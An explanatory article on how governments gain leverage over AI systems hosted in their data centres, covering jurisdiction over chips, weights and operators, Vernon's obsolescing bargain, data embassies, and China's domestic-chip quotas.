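# State leverage over AI hosted on national infrastructure: conditions on chips, models and standards

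## What a government controls when AI runs on its territory

State leverage over hosted AI is a government's ability to set terms for AI systems because they run on machines inside its borders. These machines are in data centres, large buildings that hold thousands of networked computers and their power and cooling equipment. A government that owns, funds, powers or licenses a data centre can require it to use nationally made chips, run only AI models that meet national standards, or have a nationally certified operator.

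But other states also have claims on the same machines, and those claims limit what such a government can demand. The host state is the state where the data centre is. The home state is the state whose law governs the company that made the AI model. A supplier state is one whose law still binds chip buyers after the sale, in practice chiefly the United States. One country can fill more than one of these roles.

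### One request, seven layers

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi asks a chatbot to translate a leaflet into Swahili. A Kenyan company sells the chatbot. The model behind it comes from a Chinese laboratory and runs on American chips, in a data centre that an American cloud company operates outside the city. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the production of AI into 14 layers and 137 elements, but seven layers are enough to see who can give orders that affect this request.

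A government's control starts with land and power. A large AI site draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey of the engineering limits on national AI plans. It also needs transformers, cooling and often water. The host state grants the building and water permits and, directly or through a utility that it regulates, the connection to the grid. Foreign states have almost no say in these decisions. An operator cannot easily work around a refusal, because chips need both power and cooling to run.

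A data center falls under the host state's ordinary authority, so inspectors can enter it, a court can order a seizure, and the police can enforce the order. This authority rests on the territorial principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over conduct on its territory.

The operator, which runs the data centre or the cloud service inside it, is subject to two states at once. Kenya can give orders to an American operator's local staff, while the United States can give orders to the parent company under the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2025).

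The state that supplies accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, also has some control over how they are used. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The American government licenses exports of these chips, and its conditions apply to data centres abroad. Under a rule issued on 16 November 2026, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, a supplier needs an American licence to ship chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, roughly the equivalent of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Washington therefore has a say in who else may rent machines in the building outside Nairobi. Even if Kenya seized the chips there,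 it could not make the next generation itself.

The chips come with a software stack, the programming tools that tie AI code to one maker's hardware. Nvidia's is CUDA, and the Chinese company Huawei's is CANN. The host state has hardly any control over the stack because the chip maker writes it, updates it and sets the licence terms. A state that wants to replace foreign chips with its own also has to replace or adapt this software.

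Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. China, as the laboratory's home state, can tell it what to train, what to publish and whom to serve, but has no comparable power over a copy stored in Nairobi. Kenyan authorities can order the operator to inspect, replace or delete that copy.

The last component is the user-facing service, the app the nurse types into. Its provider adds instructions and filters to the model, keeps the logs and takes the payment. Because a Kenyan company sells the service, Kenyan courts can enforce orders against it without foreign help. Enforcement would be harder against a foreign provider with no local office, though the government could still order telecoms companies to block the service.

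So Kenya has strong authority over the land, the building and the service, but weak authority over the chips and software. That makes it much easier for a host state to stop an AI service than to replace it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats AI sovereignty as a series of trade-offs, in which a state may seek control of some layers and depend on foreign providers for others. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, finds choke points at every level from minerals and energy to models and applications, and advises governments to map their dependence at each level before spending money to reduce it.

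### Training, inference and the place of the weights

Data centres mainly train AI models and run them. In training, thousands of accelerators work in sync to process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests such as the nurse's. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that changes a finished model's behaviour.

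Cruzes rates training as hard to move, because the accelerators must exchange results within very tight time limits, and inference as moderately easy to move, because an operator can copy a model to several sites but wants to stay close to users. But the weights a training run produces are files that the company can copy abroad the day the run ends, so a state that hosts training has leverage mainly while the run lasts. A state that hosts inference has leverage for as long as the service runs there, but the operator can often move the work to a neighbouring country if it accepts slightly slower replies.

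What a government controls also depends on whether the model's maker releases the weights. Makers of closed models keep the weights and sell access, while makers of open-weight models publish them for download, usually without the training data.

If the Nairobi chatbot relied on a closed model on a server in Virginia, Kenya would not be the host state. The nurse's request would leave the country, and Kenyan authorities could act only on the company that sells the chatbot and on the network that carries the text. They could not examine the model, could not keep it running if the maker withdrew it, and would have no reliable way to tell when the maker had replaced it with a new version.

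A closed model can also run inside the country. The large American cloud companies all sell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic alongside open-weight ones, according to *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI's record of who holds the world's AI chips. When a cloud company serves a closed model from a local data centre, the host state can reach the machines and staff. However, the contract between the model's maker and the cloud company still determines who may access the weights, and the maker can end that contract. Technology companies now market local hosting to governments as "sovereign AI". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys these packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and concludes that they offer more domestic control over computers, data and deployment but often rearrange a country's dependence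 on foreign providers.

An operator that stores open weights on a local disk can run the model without its maker's involvement, and can keep running that copy whatever the maker later decides. The host state can have its own experts examine the files or require the operator to fine-tune them. Locally stored weights therefore give the state more control than access to a foreign server does. Open software reduces dependence on a single vendor, but the need for chips, networks and energy remains, as Cruzes states in a companion paper, *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026).

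### Owner, funder, regulator, customer

A government can stand towards a data centre as its owner, its funder, its regulator or its customer.

The owner of an AI supercomputer decides directly what hardware to install, which models run on it and who gets time on it, but also pays for all of it. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that companies' share of total performance grew rapidly while the share held by governments and universities shrank.

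A funder writes its conditions into a grant, loan or tax agreement. These conditions bind only the companies that take the money, and usually only for the life of the contract. The conditions an operator will accept in return for funding also change once its data centre is built.

Regulation applies to every operator on a government's territory, including those that never sought public money. Apart from funding and bare statements of intent, the policy instruments that Liu and Turobov found in 117 documents are mostly regulatory. Governments restrict activities through bans or licences, require things such as reports or conformity checks, monitor without imposing duties, and ease activities, for instance through faster grid connections. Regulators can also grade operators, as the EU proposes to do with four assurance levels for cloud services.

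As a customer, a government can decline to buy. Its terms cover only the services it pays for, so a ministry that requires locally stored weights for its own chatbot does not affect the nurse's chatbot. But a government needs no new law to set these terms, and a large customer can lead suppliers to change what they offer everybody.

Governments usually combine these positions. Richardson and colleagues found similar numbers of private, public and mixed-ownership data-centre projects outside the United States. Nearly all the supercomputers were public or mixed, while ordinary data centres were most often private.

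### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Governments often present domestic data centres as a gain in sovereignty. Richardson and colleagues estimated how often foreign companies run them. For each of 193 countries, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity in 2024 whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects". They searched Google and industry databases where the answer was unclear, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with 360 billion dollars of reported investment. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

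| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The 48% figure often quoted from this work is American companies' share of reported investment value. They ran fewer than one project in five, but their projects were more expensive on average. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a proxy for computing power because most projects do not publish their chip counts. The proxy is rough because construction wages differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

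The unidentified operators matter more. They account for 36% of the value, so the American share of the sample could lie anywhere from 48% to 84%. Among the projects with a known operator it is about 75%. Two biases make the American share look too high. China publishes little about its data centres, so the Chinese share is too low, and a search for "sovereign" projects will mostly find the ones that somebody wanted to announce. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, although Richardson and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026.

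The confirmed share of the value operated by foreign companies is about 49%, with American companies accounting for 48% and Chinese companies outside China for 1%. The reported figure of about 53% is higher because it counts the whole Chinese share of 5%, most of which Chinese companies operate at home.

The paper calls each American operator abroad a "hook" for jurisdiction, meaning a legal basis on which the United States can claim authority over a building in another country. It combines its result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the possible American reach to about 76% of the world total. Such a claim is weaker than control, because whether Washington could make an American company in Kenya cut off a customer would depend on the company's cooperation,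 on treaties, and on Kenya's response.

The state that supplies the chips has even wider reach. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chip type they could identify used American-designed chips, including projects with no American operator.

Liu and Turobov find the same gap between territory and nationality across the whole supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in it, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. In their view, neither company nationality nor the location of activity gives a government control by itself.

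### Which countries host AI computing power

Most states have very little AI computing power to set terms for. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates, reported on 27 October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The American lead is widening. Ho Ying-chen (2026), in a Chinese-language news report on the same data, put the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026, and added that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies on weaker ones.

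Epoch AI relies largely on customs records, which smugglers avoid. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s reached China illegally through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, so any figure for China's share needs a wide margin of error.

Other counts rank the countries in the same order. In Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer data, the United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15% in March 2025. Liang (2026) reported in the trade paper Digitimes that, by August 2026, China had three of the sixty largest AI data centres in operation or under construction. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though that figure counts small server halls and giant AI campuses alike.

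The chips are even more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, since the five companies also own machines abroad and other companies own machines in the United States. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, proposes assessing a country by how much AI computing power is on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors.

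Epoch AI's newer shares put 72% on American soil and 18% outside both the United States and China. If American operators hold 56% of that 18%, matching their share of AI investment abroad, American reach comes to about 82%. This is close to Richardson and colleagues' earlier estimate of up to 80% for AI data centres.

The 18% is also uneven. An earlier census of public cloud data centres, which Cruzes summarises, sorted countries into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" with machines mainly suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI capacity. A government in the Compute South can set terms for running models but has little training to bargain over. A government in the Compute Desert has no AI data centre to set terms for, and can reach only the company that sells the service and the network that carries the request abroad.

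## Where the host's bargaining power comes from, and when it fades

A host government can demand only as much as it would cost the operator to go elsewhere. If an equally good site is available across the border, the host can ask for very little, even with full legal authority over the land. Its bargaining power over a single data centre also changes over the years, because the operator's cost of leaving changes.

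### The levers and the ways round them

A host government's bargaining power starts with building and water permits. An AI training site may need at least 200 acres with high-capacity power and fibre connections, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), so few plots qualify. The largest sites can draw up to 5 million gallons of water a day, about as much as a city of 50,000 people uses. In return for a permit, a government can ask for recycled cooling water, use of the waste heat or reports on energy consumption. But the operator can take the project to another town. US states and localities compete for sites in hurried, often secretive negotiations that limit their leverage, according to Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity*. Conditions also need enforcement. The EU requires data centres with a power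 demand of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy and water use, but compliance is low, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*.

Control over grid connections gives a host more leverage where power is short. The World Economic Forum cites an estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt hours of electricity in 2024 and could use 1,200 by 2035, and demand is growing faster than many grids can expand. A regulator that decides who gets connected can require the operator to pay for new lines, finance new power plants or cut its consumption at peak times. It can also offer a low electricity tariff in exchange for other concessions. An operator can respond by generating its own power or moving to a country where power is plentiful. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes Gulf states advertising energy and capital to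 developers while grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition tighten in the United States.

A government that owns the land can write conditions into the lease, including ones unrelated to land, and can end the lease if the tenant breaks them. But the tenant can rent private land instead, so public land gives the state leverage only if it comes with something extra, such as a nearby power line or a faster permit.

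In return for subsidies and tax relief, a state can obtain almost anything the operator will agree to, such as jobs, computing time for universities or, under China's guidance for state-funded data centres, the use of domestic chips. Higdon's *How America Can Put Data Centers in Service of Reindustrialization* argues that governments should require data-centre investment to support wider industrial growth. But the largest companies can do without the money, since they plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars of their own. A state that pays a grant at the start loses that leverage unless the contract lets it reclaim the money, whereas it can withdraw annual tax relief if the operator stops complying.

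A state with a stake in the data centre can appoint directors, see the accounts and vote on a sale. The private partner can accept this and still keep day-to-day control through a management contract, or it can decline to bid, as companies did when South Korea twice tendered for a national AI computing centre in 2025. A state that owns the chips also bears the loss in their value as they age. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Public Investment Fund took on that risk in May 2025, when Nvidia agreed to ship it 18,000 advanced chips as the first stage of a much larger plan, Computer Weekly reported.

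When a government bargains through public contracts, a supplier can try to keep the business by offering concessions that leave its own control intact. In 2025 Microsoft promised to raise its European data-centre capacity by 40% by 2027, store data within member states' borders and put its European operations under a board of European nationals, but it kept control of the software.

A host government's most drastic option is to close a site. It loses nothing by threatening to do so, but carrying out the threat cuts off its own users and warns other investors. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarizes a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment. It lists cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data as sources of national leverage, and warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before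 providers diversify away. An operator can prepare for a closure by keeping copies of models and data abroad. It can also go to court, as Microsoft has promised to do if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud operations.

### A landlord's terms: the US order of January 2025

The United States once planned to put conditions on models, chips and security in the same lease. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where companies could build frontier AI data centres, meaning ones able to train models that match or surpass the best of their time. The companies would own the facilities and lease the land. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order,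 required the two departments to include ten kinds of terms in the leases, as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed.

Several lease terms concerned the models. Tenants had to sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to facilitate evaluations of national-security and other significant risks. The agreement covered models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", which would include an open-weight model that a tenant had only downloaded. Tenants also had to commit, as appropriate, to giving the government access for national-security uses to models developed there, on terms at least as good as market rates. The lease terms provided for evaluation but did not require a model to meet any standard or receive approval.

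A developer that owned and operated a data centre on the land had to either buy an "appropriate share", by value, of advanced chips fabricated in the United States or follow an approved plan to make such chips usable in its data centres as soon as practicable. American-designed chips made in Taiwan did not count towards the share.

Tenants had to follow government security standards for equipment, data and model weights. They also had to report who financed the site and the models running there, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments objected to on national-security grounds. The order called for further rules within a year, with penalties, on protecting computing hardware on Defense Department land. Tenants had to pay all the costs, including environmental reviews and transmission lines, and secure enough new clean power to match their consumption hour by hour.

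The United States was in an unusually strong position because it hosted the sites, was home to most of the likely tenants and controlled exports of their chips. But its terms applied only on federal land. A company that disliked them could build on private land in Texas, so the government could not ask for more than a federal site's advantages in speed, space and power were worth to the company.

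President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, more than five months before the order's target date for starting construction. The replacement order, also in the Federal Register (2025), launched an initiative to support qualifying projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. A new president can remove leverage that rests on an executive order in a day, and a company that expects this has reason to delay signing.

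### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to its host. Before a company sinks a mine, it can choose among several countries, and nobody knows how much ore there is, so a government that wants the investment has to offer generous terms. Once the mine is producing, the risk has passed, the terms look too generous and the company cannot move the mine. The host's officials and engineers have also learned the business. The government can then raise taxes, demand shares or take the mine over. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal goes out of date as soon as the investment succeeds.

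Oil is the standard case. In the first half of the twentieth century, British and American companies held concessions that gave them exclusive rights over large territories in the Middle East. By the 1970s the producing states had replaced these with contracts that favoured them on paper. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares this history with today's "sovereign AI" packages. It stresses that formal ownership was not enough, because governments that could not examine a company's operations had little more than "token authority" over it. The same could happen to a ministry that owns half of a data centre but has nobody who can tell which models the centre runs.

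The comparison with oil fails in other respects. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas an operator can build a data centre wherever it finds enough power, cooling and network capacity. Yew and colleagues also point out that the oil states owned what the companies came to buy, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. They add that this framing can hide what the companies take in return, such as land and electricity.

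A nationalised oil field keeps producing crude that the whole world will buy, but the chips in a seized data centre fall further behind newer ones every year, and the host still needs foreign suppliers to replace them. The oil states coordinated their production in 1973, while potential AI hosts mostly compete with one another. According to the Stanford memo, even middle powers that want an alternative to American and Chinese technology face serious obstacles to collective action.

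Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing companies in developing countries in 1987 and did not find the built-in decline in investors' bargaining power that Vernon saw in mining and oil. A host that still needs the investor's next generation of technology has reason to keep the investor content. Data centres fall somewhere between a mine and such a factory. Some new rules follow Vernon's pattern and reach equipment that operators have already bought. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed barring data-centre operators from equipping their key assets with components from suppliers it designates as high-risk. Operators might have to phase out parts already installed, and could face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

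### An illustrative example: obey or leave?

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator plans a data centre whose building and grid connection cost $1,000 million and wear out evenly over 20 years. It will fill the building with $3,200 million of chips, which lose their value evenly over four years. It could rent an equivalent site at a fair price in a neighbouring country, but power there would cost $30 million more a year.

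The host now announces a new condition, such as reserving part of the capacity for local firms at a discount. Complying costs $120 million a year, or $600 million over five years. If the operator leaves after construction, it can sell the building for half its remaining value. Moving working chips puts them out of use for six months, which wastes $400 million of their useful life. The example ignores interest and compares costs over five years from each date.

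| When the condition arrives | Lost on planning or the building | Chip time lost | Dearer power | Cost of leaving | Cost of obeying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $50m | $0 | $150m | $200m | $600m | Leave |
| End of year one | $475m | $400m | $150m | $1,025m | $600m | Obey |
| End of year four | $400m | $0 | $150m | $550m | $600m | Leave, narrowly |

Before construction, the host can impose a condition costing the operator up to $40 million a year without driving it away. A year after opening, the limit is $205 million, much as Vernon would predict. By the end of year four it falls to $110 million, because the chips are due for replacement and the operator can send the new ones to the neighbouring country. If the operator installs them in the old building instead, the limit rises to $185 million within a year. The host's power over a data centre therefore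 rises and falls with each generation of chips, unlike its power over a mine, which stays high.

The result at year four depends heavily on how scarce powered sites are. If another company would pay the full remaining value for the building, leaving costs only $150 million. But if the operator had to wait a year for a grid connection abroad, its new chips would lose $800 million of useful life, and leaving would cost $1,350 million. Longer-lasting chips would delay the point at which the host's bargaining power is weakest, but would not remove it.

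An operator can also leave without closing its data centre, by running the old chips until they wear out and putting new ones elsewhere. The host is left with a working but increasingly outdated facility. A government that understands this would time its permits, tariffs and tax relief to come up for renewal shortly after new chips arrive. The operator will instead want guarantees before each large purchase.

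Companies that rent space in a data centre may find it easier to leave than its operator does. A&O Shearman notes that data-centre contracts increasingly specify how the parties will share the cost of regulatory change. If the operator passes most of that cost on to its tenants, it may comply with the state's conditions while they leave. A tenant that only runs finished models can copy the weights to another provider and owes nothing for the building once its contract ends.

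### Giving leverage away: data embassies

Some hosts offer to limit their own authority to attract customers. One way is to host a data embassy, which is a data centre, or part of one, that operates under another country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017, so that Estonia could keep copies of essential government data abroad. Luxembourg guarantees non-interference, security and continued access, and Estonia keeps authority over the data and its encryption. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), existing diplomatic law does not cover such a site, so the two states agreed to treat it in the spirit of the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects embassies. Bahrain has gone further with a general law that lets data in its cloud centres remain subject to foreign law, such as Switzerland's.

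Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation on 14 April 2025. The law would extend the idea of data embassies to commercial services. *A new framework for data embassies*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes the draft's three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would keep its own data under its own law. An extended hub would also let private operators host services there, under an agreement between the two states. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider would offer hosting under the law of a designated foreign state.

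Despite its title, the draft contains no rules on AI models, but it would affect them through its hosting rules. Under a virtual hub, the law of the designated foreign state would govern "customer content", which, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, includes software, applications and data. A model's weights would presumably qualify. According to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*, the foreign state's authorities would handle oversight, investigation and enforcement for that content. Saudi Arabia could then hardly require a model in such a hub to meet Saudi standards, even though the model ran in Saudi Arabia on Saudi power.

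The kingdom would keep the power to end an arrangement to protect its security or sovereignty. But privileges would then continue for the period agreed with the foreign state, or for up to 120 days in a virtual hub. That is ample time to copy data and weights abroad, so a customer given four months' notice would mainly face the cost of finding new machines, rather than the loss of its files that an abrupt shutdown could cause.

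The Tony Blair Institute argues that hosts accept such limits because they hope for investment that their domestic market would not attract, though it adds that demand is uncertain and the economics unproven. Hosts could also be drawn into a guest's conflicts. According to analysts quoted by Computer Weekly, Saudi Arabia also hoped that embassy status for foreign computer systems would help it obtain American chips that export controls would otherwise keep out. Washington dropped its planned controls in May 2025 and the Nvidia sale went ahead without the law, so the law may have become less urgent.

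The law was still a draft in May 2026, according to the World Economic Forum, and the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* states that the kingdom has not enacted it. Saudi Arabia also continues to court AI companies by offering computing capacity, capital and market access (Arab News, *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, 2026).

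## Requiring domestic chips

A domestic-chip requirement obliges a data centre to use accelerators made by national firms, either throughout or for a set share of its chips. The host state uses its power over land, money and permits to change the layers it controls least, the accelerators and their software stack, whereas Saudi Arabia's draft law would give up some of the host's authority to attract customers. Few countries have firms that could supply these chips, so most of the evidence comes from China. South Korea tried a milder version in 2025 and dropped it.

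### The parts of a requirement

A domestic-chip requirement needs a trigger, the fact about a data centre that brings it under the rule. China's guidance of November 2025 applies to new projects that have received any state funds. South Korea relied on public ownership. The government planned to hold 51% of the company running its national computing centre, and it attached a chip target to the project. Both triggers are legally attractive because trade law generally leaves governments more freedom over their own spending than over private purchases. A permit can also be the trigger. Baptista and Pan note in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters article on market data, that Chinese companies must seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American law lets them buy. Unlike a funding condition, an import permit also binds private operators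 that receive no state funds.

The quota then needs a unit. If a domestic accelerator does half the work of a foreign one, a centre with 1,000 of each meets a 50% quota counted in chips, but its domestic chips supply only a third of its computing power. A 50% quota counted in computing power would require 2,000 domestic chips for every 1,000 foreign ones. The American order of January 2025 counted by value, which makes a quota easier to meet as domestic chips become more expensive. With any of these units, an operator could meet the quota by buying domestic chips and leaving them idle.

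Governments also have to decide which sites under construction to exempt. If they exempt all of them, developers will rush to place orders before the rule takes effect, but if they exempt none, operators will have to scrap working equipment. China reportedly required sites less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and left officials to decide on the others case by case. Completion can be measured by money spent, floor space finished or machines installed, and a developer near the threshold will argue for whichever measure puts its site above it.

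A state can enforce a domestic-chip requirement by withholding the next payment from a site it funds or by holding imported chips at customs. It can also tell buyers which chips are acceptable. In 2026, nine Chinese AI chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and others passed a government security review that cleared them for security-sensitive sectors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

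### Why changing chips is expensive

Most AI developers write their models in a framework such as the open-source PyTorch, which breaks the model into standard operations and runs each one with a kernel, a small program tuned for one maker's hardware. Nvidia's kernels are part of CUDA and Huawei's are part of CANN. A common model that uses only standard operations may need little more than a change of settings to move to another maker's chip. But a laboratory that has written its own CUDA kernels for speed has to rewrite them for the new chip. Its engineers then have to check that the model still gives the same answers, because two chips can round numbers differently and these differences can build up over a long training run. After that, they tune the whole system again until it runs fast enough.

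Adapting to domestic chips takes more work for a centre that trains models than for one that runs them. Inference uses a fairly stable set of operations, so engineers can adapt a finished model once and serve it for months. Training involves more code, and researchers keep changing it.

A quota below 100% requires the operator to run two kinds of chip side by side. According to PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators...*, combining Nvidia's machines with domestic ones is a considerable technical challenge. An operator can avoid most of this difficulty by using one set of machines for training and the other for inference, but then neither set can easily take on extra work when the other is overloaded.

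Memory matters as much as software. In a simple design, a chip reads all of a model's weights from memory for each word or word fragment it produces. With 70 gigabytes of weights and memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second, one reading takes 35 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 29 fragments a second. Halving the memory speed halves that limit, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. American controls restrict China's access to it. Chinese manufacturers are considering large quantities of DDR5, a cheaper and slower type, as a replacement, according to *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

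Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 accelerators, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72. The Huawei system draws over four times as much power as Nvidia's and uses 2.5 times as much energy per unit of computing, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by the AI news site Aigazine. Together these figures imply that the Huawei system does roughly 1.6 times as much computing, with each chip contributing about 30% of what an Nvidia chip does. Operators need a larger network to connect so many chips, and they pay about $8 million for each system, according to Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

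Using more than three chips to do the work of one also strains a short supply. Chinese chip designers depend heavily on one domestic manufacturer, SMIC. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst at Maybank told The Straits Times. Manufacturing abroad has also become harder. TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers in late 2026 and steered them towards much older production processes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

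### China's quotas

China has mostly tightened its domestic chip requirements step by step since 2024. The published documents come from cities, while the national measures are known largely from unnamed sources.

| Date | Who or what it covers | Domestic share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | New AI computing centres in Shanghai | Over 50% of computing chips by 2025 | Published city plan |
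| March 2025 | AI computing power in Shanghai | Over 70% by 2027 | Published city document |
| 2025 | Data-centre operators nationwide | Over 50% of chips | One unnamed adviser |
| November 2025 | New sites with state funds | All AI chips | Two unnamed people |
| January 2026 | Companies buying Nvidia's H200 | 30 domestic for every 70 Nvidia | Trade press, no named source |
| June 2026 | Planned national computing network | At least 80% of technology | Unnamed people; still a draft |

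Twelve city departments issued the first Shanghai plan, which also set a 50% target for domestic storage, according to SMM (2024), a metals-market news service. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission defined the city's second target differently, as a share of computing power, and required that power to be "self-controllable", a Chinese policy term for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. The city of Beijing's 2024 draft policy instead offered subsidies to firms that bought Chinese-made graphics processors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*.

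The South China Morning Post quoted a data-centre industry adviser as saying that Shanghai's 50% quota had become mandatory nationwide, and PC Gamer repeated the claim. FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, went further in September 2025 and ordered large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, citing worries about their vulnerability. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls.

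The order on state-funded sites followed within weeks. Reuters reported it, citing two people familiar with the matter, in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), republished by Free Malaysia Today. The sources did not identify the regulators behind the order, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. They described it as guidance, which officials can usually relax or reinterpret without changing a law, although FDD calls it legislation.

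It could apply very widely, because most Chinese data centres have had some state help with construction. AI data-centre projects had drawn over $100 billion in state funding since 2021. One of the two people said a private company had planned to use Nvidia chips in a project in a northwestern province, but the project stopped before construction began.

The reported guidance was strictest with sites that had barely started, whereas Vernon's theory would predict the harshest terms for finished sites, whose owners can no longer walk away. The guidance makes sense if officials mainly wanted to redirect the next round of purchases and waste as little working equipment as possible.

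The draft plan of June 2026 relies on public ownership as well as state money. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was designing a network of computing hubs costing about 2 trillion yuan over five years. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the hubs. The 80% domestic share would apply to technology in general, including AI chips. If officials counted it by value across all equipment, an operator could spend the remaining 20% on foreign accelerators, though The Decoder expects the plan to shut out Nvidia and AMD in practice.

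### The electricity discount

Chinese technology companies complained to regulators about the cost of running domestic chips, most of which use more energy than Nvidia's. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting large data centres' electricity bills by up to half if they used domestic chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia AI chips*. Press accounts of the discount come from a Financial Times article of 4 November 2025 that cited unnamed sources.

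Whether the discount is large enough depends on how much more energy the domestic chips use. Let *p* be the ordinary price of power and *E* the energy an Nvidia chip uses for a given piece of work, so the electricity for that work costs *pE*. A domestic chip uses *k* times the energy, and its owner pays a price reduced by a fraction *d*, so the electricity for the same work costs (1 − *d*)*p* × *kE*. The two bills are equal when (1 − *d*)*k* = 1, or *d* = 1 − 1/*k*.

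| Energy use relative to Nvidia (*k*) | Price cut needed to break even | Domestic user's bill at half price, if the Nvidia user pays 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 65 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 75 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 100 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 125 |

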